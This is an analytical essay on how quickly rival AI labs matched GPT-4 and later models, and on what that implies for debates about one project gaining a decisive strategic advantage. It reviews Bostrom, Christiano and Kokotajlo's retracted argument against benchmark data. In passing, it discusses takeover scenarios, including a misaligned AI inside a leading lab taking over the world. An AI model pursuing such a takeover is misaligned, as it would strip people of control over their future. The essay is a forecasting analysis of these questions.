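# Frontier AI lab parity and fast-following, 2022 to 2025, as evidence against single-leader outcomes

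## Single-leader outcomes and what was predicted before 2022

Frontier AI lab parity, in which several companies' best AI models are about equally capable and no company stays far ahead for long, fairly describes the years from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and rivals had models of similar ability about a year later. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, and rivals matched it within months. A *frontier developer* is a company whose best model is at or near the highest capability reached so far. A *fast follower* reaches that level soon after the leader, usually at lower cost. Some followers also published *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

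For years before 2022, people who thought about advanced AI debated the fear that a single project could pull so far ahead of the others that it would control the future. They had almost nothing to observe, so they relied on historical analogies and simple models of how inventions spread. Some of their arguments depend on quantities that can now be roughly estimated from the 2022 to 2025 record, especially how long a lead lasts and how much of the field's progress the leader produces by itself.

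### Singletons, decisive leads and several winners

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, called the single-winner outcome a *singleton*. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. The definition leaves open what kind of thing the agency is. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that no rival could threaten, and even a moral code that enforces itself, provided enough people adopted it and could tell who was cheating. A singleton may contain any number of people pursuing their own ends, as a liberal state does, and they might hardly notice it.

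Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, and he did not consider this bad in itself. A singleton could end arms races and solve other coordination problems that independent powers fail to solve. But if it goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it, because nobody remains outside to outcompete it or set a better example.

He also saw several ways a singleton could form. One agency might gain a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology and use it to stop others from catching up. Nations might also build a singleton gradually by agreement, or quickly after a catastrophe. A close race between AI companies is evidence about the first route only, because even ten evenly matched companies could end up under one world government.

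The first route requires a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The term comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) summarised the relevant chapter for an online reading group, whose members then looked for historical cases. One member, Joshua Fox, proposed the American atomic monopoly just after 1945. Another doubted this, arguing that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and so would have survived the loss of a few cities. Grace observed that even if the United States could have dominated the world that way, a small group inside the bomb project could hardly have done so.

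Her remark reflects an ambiguity found throughout the debate. The "leader" may be a company, a state or an AI system, and an argument about one may not apply to the others. Grace, following Bostrom, distinguished the people who work on a project from the people who control it. She added that a project's managers may not be those who decide what the finished AI does. A company could sell versions of one system to thousands of buyers with different goals. Its AI would then be everywhere, and perhaps more productive than the rest of the world combined, but nobody would have a decisive strategic advantage because the copies would not act as a unit. Bostrom thought a superintelligent AI with such an advantage would be more likely to use it than a human group would.

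The alternative to a single-leader outcome is a *multipolar outcome*, in which several actors hold advanced AI and none can dominate the rest. Such an outcome may or may not be peaceful.

### Two ways to measure a lead

A lead has a size in time and a size in ability, and people often quote one as if it were the other. The *lag* is the time between the leader reaching a capability and a follower reaching it, in months. The *capability gap* is the difference in measured ability between them on the same date. As long as progress is steady, a simple relation connects the two:

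capability gap ≈ pace of progress × lag

If the field gains 10 points a year on some scale of ability, a follower six months behind the leader is 5 points behind. If the pace then rises tenfold, a six-month lag means a 50-point gap, and keeping the gap at 5 points would require cutting the lag to about 18 days. So when progress accelerates, a follower can be catching up in time while falling further behind in ability. The most instructive mistake in this literature, discussed below, came from confusing these two measures.

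### Bostrom's comparison of two durations

Bostrom's 2014 case rests on comparing the lag between the leading project and the next with the length of the *takeoff*, the passage from AI at about human level to AI far beyond it. According to *Superintelligence 6*, the reading group's notes, he calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. He looked at the lag in earlier technological races, including the atomic bomb and the space programmes, and found that leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead.

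Whether one project finishes far ahead of the others depends mostly on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the leader's head start. If the takeoff lasts a day and the nearest rival is three months behind, the leader finishes before the rival's takeoff begins. If it lasts thirty years, a three-month lead hardly matters, and many projects go through it together. Moderate takeoffs are harder to predict because the range of possible durations overlaps with the range of possible lags between projects. With a six-month lag, an eight-month takeoff leaves the second project just starting when the first is two months from finishing, while a three-year takeoff leaves them much closer.

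Even an overlap does not guarantee several winners. Grace reports Bostrom's point that if progress speeds up, a project can start just behind the leader and still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. Suppose a takeoff lasts a year, with a system's ability doubling in the first six months and each later doubling taking half as long as the one before. A rival follows the same path, always three months behind. After nine months, the leader has four times its starting ability and the rival has twice. After eleven months and a week, the leader has sixteen times its starting ability and the rival still has less than four times.

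In Bostrom's account, progress speeds up after "crossover", the point beyond which most of the input to further improvement comes from the AI itself. Before crossover, most improvement comes from the rest of the world, which, as Grace noted, suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast as the leader. A leader's chance to break away on its own therefore comes late, if at all.

In Bostrom's account, the size of the lead also depends on how quickly ideas spread, whether governments regulate the winner or take its winnings, and whether being far ahead makes it easier to stay ahead. He thought that large powers who saw an intelligence explosion coming would want to monitor or control the projects involved, which is easier with big projects than with small secret ones. The reading group also argued over how much a follower gains by watching the leader closely. By one member's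 account, Bostrom thought that a rival would still need months to change its approach. That member could not see why, since anyone with the leader's code could run it. Another answered that a rival may have different computing resources and may take a while to accept that its own approach has lost.

Three years later, Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) described how easily ideas spread between AI developers. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and sometimes released the code, and staff and interns carried ideas with them when they moved. Talented researchers want to publish to build their reputations, so companies that want to hire them have to let them. Bostrom expected greater openness about code and science to tighten competition around the time advanced AI arrives and to make it less likely that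 a small group monopolises the benefits. He worried that a developer with rivals close behind might skip any safety method that slows it down. He did not think openness would eliminate the lag between leader and followers. Copying and implementing an idea takes time and effort, so whoever has it first has a short monopoly even if they share it immediately.

### Christiano's expectation that progress would spread

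The reading group's 2014 notes also include a dissent by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. He wrote that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or in wartime through a country or coalition, rather than giving a small group a decisive strategic advantage. In his view, a small group with better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its advantage is large enough to make up for its size. It also usually has good reason to sell or lease its technology, because a technology is worth more when more people use it.

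He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. That would make its budget equivalent to ten trillion dollars, which he noted was still a modest fraction of total output. He thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely.

A member of the group, Diego Caleiro, found this bar too high. He argued that a project need not outproduce the world, since it might only have to defeat the world's armies, or it might steal. Christiano answered that AI looked better suited to production than to war, and that governments would more probably seize the assets of a firm that was becoming dominant than let it seize theirs. But he allowed that a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could suddenly hold 90% if some resource, such as the capacity for AI research, went from a minor part of the economy to the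 most valuable thing in it. That would have to happen fast and surprise most people. Without such a change, he saw little reason to treat AI as an exception.

So the dispute is about how abruptly AI capabilities would improve. Robin Hanson, an economist who had spent nine years as an AI researcher, had taken Christiano's side earlier. He had never seen one reasonable choice of overall design do hugely better than another, and he thought most of the gains in big systems came from getting many details right. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) developed the case, arguing that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, since that is easier. The slightly worse one will already change the economy and the military balance a great deal. The best system will therefore arrive in a world full of systems nearly as good, and the step up will be small.

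The standard counterexample is human evolution. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued for a sudden takeoff, pointed out that chimpanzee and human brains are alike in most respects, yet humans can do vastly more. Intelligence may depend on some missing ingredient that would put whoever finds it first far ahead. Christiano gave this some weight, but evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill with technology, whereas AI developers work on useful ability at every stage and would be expected to find the easy gains early.

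Christiano's "slow" takeoff is faster than what Bostrom calls slow. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of their later debate, gives Christiano's test as whether world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, far beyond anything on record for the world as a whole. The same account reports that he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

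### Kokotajlo's argument that a short lead could be enough

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, a writer on AI forecasting, argued that a continuous takeoff could still produce a single winner, although many readers had taken the opposite from Christiano. He accepted Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and argued that even then there was a chance of 30% or more that one AI project, or one AI, would gain the ability to take over the world. He mainly feared that an AI with the wrong goals inside the leading project would take over, rather than a company.

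He began by claiming that, several times in the past three centuries, the strongest state could have beaten the entire world of thirty years before. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, once iron-hulled steamships arrived, and in a dogfight between aircraft built thirty years apart, the newer ones would keep winning until they ran out of ammunition. Using the Elo scale from chess, on which a 400-point advantage means winning about nine games in ten, he guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points above the whole world of 1910. A thirty-year lead would therefore have been decisive, but no state ever had one.

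He then adjusted for faster progress. If progress is 10 times faster, three years bring as much change as thirty did before, and if it is 100 times faster, 0.3 years (under four months) are enough to do the same. A lead of 0.3 to 3 years should therefore be enough, and leads of that length are common in technology.

The usual objection to the idea that one project could gain and keep a lead was that it would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo used a small model to argue against this. In the model, many projects make discoveries, and each decides whether to publish a discovery or keep it secret. Every project can use everything public plus its own secrets. The project with the most secrets has the most knowledge to work with, so it discovers slightly faster than any other project and its lead grows, even though the others together discover far more than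 it does.

The model fails if secrets get out, most likely through spies and leakers or because a company needs money and has to sell products that reveal its technology. He argued that spies and leakers are people in ordinary institutions, so their success rate should rise only a little while research speeds up enormously. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to make a bomb. He also argued that AI companies could go for years without profit. DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, was losing its parent about a billion dollars a year at the time. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home by law and failed, but far more information leaks from an entire economy than from one company.

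He then described a scenario in which leading companies "go quiet", funded by investors or governments. The front-runner starts a year ahead, but its lead shrinks to six months, which he wrote would by then equal 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. His own multiplier of 10 to 100 gives only 5 to 50 years, so at the lower speeds the lead falls well short of the thirty years he had called decisive.

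Readers also disputed the historical evidence. One argued that a 1939 German army sent back to 1910 would have run out of fuel because the industry of the time could not supply it, and Kokotajlo allowed that this might be right. The same reader pointed out that the United States suffered a political defeat in Afghanistan despite an overwhelming technological lead. Another questioned whether the thirty-year figure applied to a small project, since it came from large countries that already made up a fair part of the world, whereas a project spending a billion dollars a year is about one hundred-thousandth of the world economy. Kokotajlo replied that Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with less than a hundred-thousandth of the region's income and population and ruled it three years later. The example shows that income is a poor measure of who can conquer whom. But Cortés was also helped by local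 allies and smallpox, and it is not obvious what would help an AI company in the same way.

### Christiano's reply: trade and capital

The objection of most lasting interest came from Christiano, in the comments on the post. In Kokotajlo's model, a project uses public knowledge and its own discoveries, but real companies also routinely pay to use one another's private inventions. A project that refuses to sell has less money to buy with, so it falls behind competitors that sell and reinvest. If its secrets made it that much more productive than everyone else, it could become dominant simply by selling products. Christiano thought that until a project is a large part of the world economy, revenue lets it grow faster than secrecy does.

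Kokotajlo and Christiano disagreed because they had different views of what AI research consists of. Kokotajlo pictured rare, clever people talking in a room, which is easy to keep secret. Christiano thought most of the progress came from computing power, energy, data and other software, and that their share would grow as AI became more important. All of these cost money and come from outside the project. A project with more computing power than all others combined would need a large share of the world's spending, so it would in effect be a coalition of states.

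Kokotajlo still disagreed about timing. He accepted that projects that sell their AI win in the long run, but argued that a takeoff is short, and that rich parent companies or patient investors can fund a secretive project for a few years. He also explained how Christiano's view answers this argument. If AI is making the economy boom, anyone rich enough to fund the leader this year will be relatively poor in three years, unless the leader has been selling. Wei Dai, another participant, suggested a middle way, in which a company sells the use of its AI as a service but keeps its workings secret, as Google does with its search engine. In 2019, this seemed like a way to earn revenue without giving away the secret.

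The two turned out to have similar views about states. Christiano readily agreed that a major power might pull ahead technologically and then easily win a war, over shorter and shorter periods as progress accelerates. He doubted that a company could do the same.

### The retraction of January 2021

Kokotajlo promised an improved version of the post but never finished it, because while answering his critics he found an error they had missed. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, he restated the argument as well as he could, explained the error, and recommended against including the original post in a collection of the forum's best work.

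He still believed that the lead needed for dominance shrinks as progress speeds up, and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are common. But he no longer claimed that a project could readily hold such a lead through the takeoff. He had weighed the factors in a table. A project's lead could shrink because of spies, leaks, and the income it loses by not selling. It could grow through the use of hoarded discoveries, lobbying for rules that keep competitors out, a known front-runner's ability to attract talent and investment, and snowball effects such as more users bringing in more data. The factors that increase a lead looked stronger, but the table left out the most important factor that shrinks one.

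The error was to treat a lead in ideas as a lead in time. If one project is 90 ideas ahead of another, its lead in years depends on how fast the other is gaining ideas. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many hoarded ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

Kokotajlo compared competing projects to two identical cars accelerating one after the other up the ramp to a motorway. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, because the one in front is going faster, but if it entered the ramp three seconds ahead, it is still three seconds ahead on the motorway. Suppose both cars gain 3 metres per second every second until they reach 30 metres per second. The first car is 13.5 metres ahead when the second starts, and 90 metres ahead once both are at full speed. Similarly, if every project keeps all its discoveries to itself, the leader's lead in ideas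 grows but its lead in time stays the same.

Real projects share a great deal, so he then supposed that the leader makes only 10% of its ideas in-house and takes the other 90% from public discoveries. This is as if most of the first car's acceleration came from a strong wind blowing equally on both cars. The first car's lead then grows slightly in distance but shrinks dramatically in time.

In an example with invented numbers that keep Kokotajlo's proportions, a leader is 90 ideas ahead of its rival. Each year the leader gains 30 ideas, 27 from the public pool and 3 of its own, while the rival gains the same 27 and 2 of its own, so the lead is about three years. If everything then speeds up tenfold, the leader gains 300 ideas a year and the rival 290. After three years at that pace, the lead has grown from 90 ideas to 120, but the rival can gain 120 ideas in about five months. By Kokotajlo's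 own rule, a world moving ten times faster calls for a three-year lead, so the leader's is far too short.

He concluded that holding a three-year lead through such a takeoff is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one would have been during the twentieth century. He told a commenter that this led to something close to the opposite of his original conclusion. Acceleration works against a decisive strategic advantage to the extent that many parties contribute to the progress.

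The 2019 argument fails in this model only because projects share 90% of the research. If every project hoarded everything, the lead would stay at three years while the lead required for dominance fell from thirty years to three, and the argument would hold. The model does not require the shared portion to stay that high, as Kokotajlo recognized. He thought that having 30% of the strategically relevant research inside one company at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. He derived neither that 30% nor the 10% kept private in the model, and the two figures are not far apart.

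He had other reservations. States could still pull ahead, as Christiano had granted, and a company might gain control of a state through lobbying and "maybe some skullduggery" without fighting it. Leaks and espionage would probably not speed up as much as research, so he thought a decisive advantage was "probably" more likely this time than in earlier periods of rapid change. He said he was confused because his model implied that leads disappear, while his reading of history suggested that power keeps concentrating. When a reader asked whether dominance might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time, he answered that it might, and that his model was rather makeshift. The distinction matters in war, because an army facing weapons a generation better than its own is at a disadvantage even if it could build them within months.

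### What each view led one to expect

None of these writers forecast the lag between AI companies in 2023 or 2025, but their arguments do imply different things about those years.

Bostrom's argument implies the least about how close AI labs would be from 2022 to 2025. He expected the leading project to be a few months to a few years ahead of the next, so lags in that range do not count against him. If a takeoff lasted minutes or days, even the shortest realistic lag would be too long for followers to catch up. The record can be relevant only to a moderate takeoff, where it matters whether the second project is two months or two years behind. Evidence of how long a takeoff lasts would matter more, but none could be collected before a takeoff occurred.

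Christiano's view is easier to disprove. If he was right, each impressive system should have had slightly worse predecessors, several companies should have been close behind any leader, and the leaders should have been selling access widely and raising enormous sums for computing power. A sudden jump that no other company could come close to matching for years would have been evidence against his view, as would a company that stayed ahead without selling anything.

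If the 2019 argument was right, the leading companies should at some point have stopped discussing their work, held back the best of it, and kept or extended their lead. If the retraction is right, the lag in months should shrink as the whole field speeds up, while the gap in measured ability may hold steady or even widen. Testing these predictions requires both measurements, because a shrinking lag alone is consistent with either an evenly matched race or a leader slowly pulling away in ability. It also requires an estimate of how much of the leader's progress comes from its own work, because that share determines whether the retraction applies. That share would rise if AI systems inside one company began to do most of its research, which is the premise of later arguments about a software intelligence explosion.

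## 2022 to 2024: how rivals caught up with GPT-4

Rivals had already caught up with OpenAI once, before GPT-4 existed. In May 2020, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model (a program that learns to predict text) with 175 billion parameters. Ben Cottier wrote case studies of GPT-3 and eight similar models in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022). He found that DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months. Meta took 23 months to produce OPT-175B, the first successful deliberate attempt to copy GPT-3. OPT-175B's accuracy was about 2% lower than GPT-3's on average across 14 benchmarks.

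The first figure measures how soon a strong laboratory could match GPT-3. The second measures how soon outsiders could get a model of that kind, since Meta let researchers download OPT-175B on request. The first figure relies on DeepMind having Gopher in December 2020, which few people knew at the time because DeepMind didn't describe it publicly until December 2021. Cottier estimated that DeepMind could have published nine months sooner, and OpenAI four months sooner. The announcements were about 19 months apart, but DeepMind was probably closer to 11 months behind.

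Cottier finished his study around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, on 30 November 2022, and GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. The GPT-3 paper had described the model's design and training settings in detail, but OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training data and *compute* (the computing power used to train it), citing competition as one reason. Cottier had put a 70% chance on the leading developers publishing less. OpenAI's approach was close to Wei Dai's idea of selling access to an AI while keeping its workings secret, so GPT-4 is a fair test of how long such an arrangement protects a lead.

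### GPT-4's year in front

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it. The median lead since then has been about seven weeks. The index, produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model. The table also includes scores from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions that Epoch AI ran on the models itself.

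| Developer and model | Date | Months after GPT-4 | ECI (confidence interval) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 (first version) | 14 March 2023 | 0 | 125.8 (121.4–133.4) | – |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 (June version) | 13 June 2023 | 3 | 121.7 (118.4–125.2) | 33% |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Opus | 4 March 2024 | 12 | 126.9 (124.5–131.9) | 48% |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14 May 2024 | 14 | 127.1 (124.3–131.7) | 45% |
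| Meta, Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 16 | 129.0 (126.6–132.9) | 51% |

For a sense of scale, GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI's cheaper model of the time, scores 118.0, so about 8 points separate it from GPT-4.

By its own account, Google caught up with GPT-4 after nine months, but on the ECI it took fourteen. In December 2023 Google announced Gemini Ultra and claimed that it beat the best earlier results on 30 of 32 benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Google reported 90.0% for Gemini Ultra against 86.4% for GPT-4. But the 90.0% came from a method that drew on 32 attempts at each question. With five worked examples and a single attempt, which is how OpenAI had tested GPT-4, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%.

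These leads also ended less sharply than the dates suggest. Epoch AI counts any higher score as a change of leader, and Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 by one point, well inside the margin of error. GPT-4's June version scores four points lower than the first. Measured against the June version, Meta would have caught up earlier, in April 2024, when Llama 3 70B scored 122.5. The year-long lead holds with either version, because no rival matched even the June one during 2023. Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 119.4 that July, and the smaller Gemini Pro, which Google released in December, scored 116.7.

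GPQA Diamond was too hard to separate the models of 2023. Claude 2 scored 35% and GPT-4 scored 33%, but guessing gives 25% on its four-option questions, and each score has a standard error of about three points. Claude 2's slightly higher score is therefore not good evidence that it had caught up with GPT-4.

*GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, The Decoder's short news report on Epoch AI's finding, offered two readings: either GPT-4 was an outlier that rivals needed a long time to match, or competition has become much fiercer since. Both can be true, but the scores also suggest that rivals caught up partly because the best models were improving slowly. The highest ECI score rose only about 4 points in fifteen months, from 125.8 in March 2023 to 130.0 in June 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It rose nearly 13 points in the next six months. OpenAI did improve GPT-4 in the meantime.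 GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, scored 43% on GPQA Diamond but has no ECI score, so the index may understate how far ahead OpenAI was that winter. But OpenAI did not release a much larger model until February 2025, when it released GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI estimates took 18 times GPT-4's compute.

How far behind a 16-month lag leaves a lab depends on how fast the best models are improving. Meta took 16 months to match GPT-4's original score, but on the day it released Llama 3.1 405B, it was only one point behind the best model in the world and level with GPT-4o, OpenAI's newest flagship, which was ten weeks old. At the pace of late 2024, the same lag would have left Meta more than 30 points behind.

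### Open-weight models and the crowd at GPT-4's scale

Llama 3.1 405B also mattered because anyone could download it. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports the same delay of more than a year on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, where Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had by then moved well past GPT-4.

*How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024), a study led by Ben Cottier at Epoch AI, found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark, and by about 15 months in training compute. It summarized the lag as about a year. Epoch AI has since put the average lag on its Capabilities Index (ECI) at three months, and at four months for the period since January 2026.

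The range of 5 to 22 months is wide because the measured lag depends heavily on the choice of test. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, describes Meta's Llama 2 70B of July 2023 as the first open model to approach the frontier, but on the ECI it scored nearly 13 points below GPT-4 and was behind even GPT-3.5 Turbo. Public tests may also overstate followers' progress, because followers can train towards them. A 2026 analysis with the same title as Cottier's, *How far behind are open models?*, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

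Meanwhile, the number of developers able to train a model of GPT-4's size grew quickly. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP), with a wide margin of error because OpenAI disclosed so little. By June 2025, Epoch had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ FLOP, from established rivals and from newer firms such as Mistral in France, xAI in the United States and Zhipu in China.

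Scale alone did not make these models as capable as GPT-4. Zhipu's GLM-4 probably took about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, yet in June 2024 it scored 36% on GPQA Diamond, far below Claude 3 Opus. By then, developers could also match GPT-4 with less compute. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, which anyone could download from September 2024, reached 129.1 on the ECI with a little over a third of GPT-4's estimated compute. The count of 30 shows that training runs of this size had become common, but it is a poor guide to how capable the models were.

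### The narrowing spread, and what votes can measure

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* gave the most widely quoted figures for convergence. They come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site converts the votes into scores like those used in chess. The score gap between the first- and tenth-ranked models fell from 11.9% in the 2024 report to 5.4% in early 2025. The gap between the top two fell from 4.9% in 2023 to 0.7% in 2024. Between January 2024 and February 2025, the best closed model's lead over the best open one shrank from 8.0% to 1.7%.

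A percentage is an odd way to express these differences. Chess-style scores have no natural zero, and adding 1,000 points to every model would shrink all the percentages without changing a single predicted vote. It is more informative to convert them into chances of winning. The formula is

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where *d* is A's score minus B's. If the top score is about 1,300, a 4.9% difference is 64 points, and the leader wins about 59% of votes. A 0.7% difference is 9 points, and the leader wins about 51%. The first model's expected share against the tenth falls from about 71% to 60%. So voters really did find the leading models harder to tell apart, though even the earlier differences were modest.

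Votes of this kind are good evidence about which answers people prefer to their everyday questions. The questions keep changing and have no answer key, so developers cannot train a model to memorise the answers. The votes are weaker evidence about how well models handle the hardest tasks. If two models both answer an everyday question well, voters choose by taste, and a voter who cannot check a proof may prefer the one that sounds more confident. In 2024, Chatbot Arena's operators found that length and formatting influenced votes, and they began to publish rankings that corrected for both.

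Voters can be almost evenly split between two models that differ considerably in ability, as a later pair shows. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an Epoch AI essay on whether developers with little compute can compete, reports that voters preferred GPT-5 to its smaller version, GPT-5 mini, only about 56% of the time. Yet the two are 4 points apart on the ECI, as much as the whole frontier gained between March 2023 and June 2024. Hard tasks matter most to whether one project could pull away, and the Stanford figures probably overstate how close the top models were on those tasks. Still, the ECI figures, which do not depend on taste, support the same conclusion as the votes.

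### The leaked Google memo

People in the industry had been arguing since 2023 about whether any lead could last. In May of that year, SemiAnalysis published "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI", a leaked document by a Google researcher. In business, a moat is whatever keeps competitors from taking a firm's customers. The researcher thought the open-source community was overtaking Google and OpenAI while they watched each other.

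The evidence in the Google memo was about two months old. Meta had given researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and the weights leaked to the public in early March. Within weeks, hobbyists were running versions on laptops and phones. They improved the model with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, so the work took a single graphics card and perhaps an evening. The memo's author claimed that open developers were doing with $100 and 13 billion parameters what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. He concluded that Google had no secret worth guarding, that very large models were slowing it down, and that customers would not pay for a restricted model once a free one was about as good. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that summer that the memo was genuine but that he disagreed with its conclusions.

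Cottier's study had already given reasons for doubt. He found that compute was the main obstacle to building a model like GPT-3, followed by expertise, and was 85% confident that nobody outside well-funded companies and their partners had built one. LoRA made it cheap to adapt an existing model but not to train one from scratch, so the hobbyists depended on Meta having paid to train LLaMA.

The broad claim about secrets held up over the following year. Neither Google nor OpenAI had anything that held rivals back for long, and GPT-4's undisclosed methods kept OpenAI ahead for about a year. The narrower claims were less accurate. The small models of spring 2023, including imitations such as Alpaca, did not catch GPT-4. The first open model to outscore the original GPT-4 on the ECI was Llama 3.1 405B, which had 405 billion parameters and used nearly twice GPT-4's estimated compute. Its developer,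 Meta, was one of the richest companies in the world, and large models had not slowed it down. Customers also kept paying for closed models, and three years later the software analyst firm RedMonk (2026) still described frontier models as universally proprietary.

However, the author was early about small models. In December 2024, about 21 months after GPT-4 came out, Microsoft released Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters. It scores 131.0 on the ECI, above GPT-4, and took less than a twentieth of GPT-4's estimated compute to train. By then, the frontier had moved beyond GPT-4.

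### Why following cost less than leading

Economists use the term *spillover* for knowledge that one firm pays to find and others get without bearing the full cost. Spillovers are the usual explanation for how rivals caught up, and Kokotajlo's retraction holds only if they are large. But the term covers several processes, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

GPT-3's published training settings helped its followers modestly. Cottier estimated that EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, saved about a month by copying them, and that publishing all such settings saved a follower about 8% of the compute needed for a copy. A more general discovery could save much more compute. In 2022 DeepMind published a better rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of text it learns from, and Cottier reckoned that this alone cut the compute for a model of GPT-3's ability by a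 factor of three. OpenAI could use the rule too, though it came from a rival. GPT-4's paper contained almost nothing a competitor could copy, but three companies still matched the model within 16 months, presumably because most of what they needed was public before GPT-4 came out. That included the transformer, the design behind all these models, which Google researchers had published in 2017.

Some of the remaining knowledge spread when researchers changed jobs. Former OpenAI staff, several of whom had worked on GPT-3, founded Anthropic in 2021, and Anthropic was the first to pass GPT-4. Three researchers from Meta and DeepMind founded Mistral in the spring of 2023. By February 2024 it had a model, Mistral Large, that scored 120.9 on the ECI, just below GPT-4's June version. The company said it had spent under 20 million euros on training. A new firm could not have got that far in under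 a year from published papers alone, without people who had done similar work before. Cottier estimated that building a GPT-3-like model took a core team with at least two years of experience, between them, in training large models. Such a team is small, and a leader can hardly stop everyone with that experience from leaving. Epoch AI's essay adds that researchers also move from poorer laboratories to richer ones, so job changes do not always help the follower.

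Money could buy most of the remaining ingredient. The GPT-3 case gives the clearest comparison of costs:

| Cottier's estimates | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Compute cost including trial runs | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Meta paid about a seventh as much as OpenAI for the final training run. But Meta used a newer Nvidia chip that could be up to six times as efficient as the one OpenAI used, so most of the saving may have come from waiting two years and buying better hardware. That part of the saving is not a spillover, because a leader can buy the same chips.

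GPT-4's followers saved less on compute. Meta used more of it than OpenAI had. At an assumed rental price of 1.90 euros per chip per hour, the 20 million euros Mistral spent would have covered about half of GPT-4's estimated training compute. These companies could all obtain chips or the money to rent them. Amazon and Google, both of which rent out computing power, committed billions of dollars to Anthropic in 2023. This is roughly what Christiano expected when he argued that research would depend on things a project has to buy from outside. The need for chips or the money to rent them also explains why there were a handful of successful followers rather than hundreds.

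Knowing that something can be done may have mattered most for the strongest rivals. Before GPT-3, Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and compute to build such a model. In Cottier's account, they lacked only the knowledge of how useful it would be and how reliably larger models improved, which OpenAI supplied by announcing its results. He estimated that if OpenAI had stayed silent, someone else would have made the discovery six months later, with a range of one to eighteen months. On his central estimate, then, OpenAI could not have kept its lead for long by withholding its results.

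The clearest example of this comes from biology. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, won a blind prediction contest in late 2020. For the next seven months, outsiders knew its general design but not the exact architecture or training methods. A small academic team used that time to build its own system, RoseTTAFold, and published it on 15 July 2021, the same day DeepMind published the details of AlphaFold 2. According to Epoch AI's essay, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of how well a predicted shape fits the real one, against 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half the compute. The academics got that close knowing only the general design and that it worked, and the ten-point gap is a rough measure of the advantage DeepMind gained from secrecy. The case doesn't apply neatly to language models, because RoseTTAFold needed only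 about 1/15,000 of GPT-4's training compute. A university can afford that much, so knowledge was the only real obstacle.

The last supposed saving, that a follower need not repeat the leader's failed experiments, has the least support. In Cottier's figures, OpenAI spent about three dollars on other runs for every dollar it spent on GPT-3's final one. Meta, which was copying a model whose design and settings were public, still spent about two and a half. These estimates are rough, and the true ratios could differ a good deal, but they suggest that a follower has to find out for itself why its training run keeps crashing, even if it has read the leader's published work. The Epoch AI essay reports that two Chinese followers, MiniMax and Zhipu, also use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. One would expect the opposite if spillovers spared followers the experiments.

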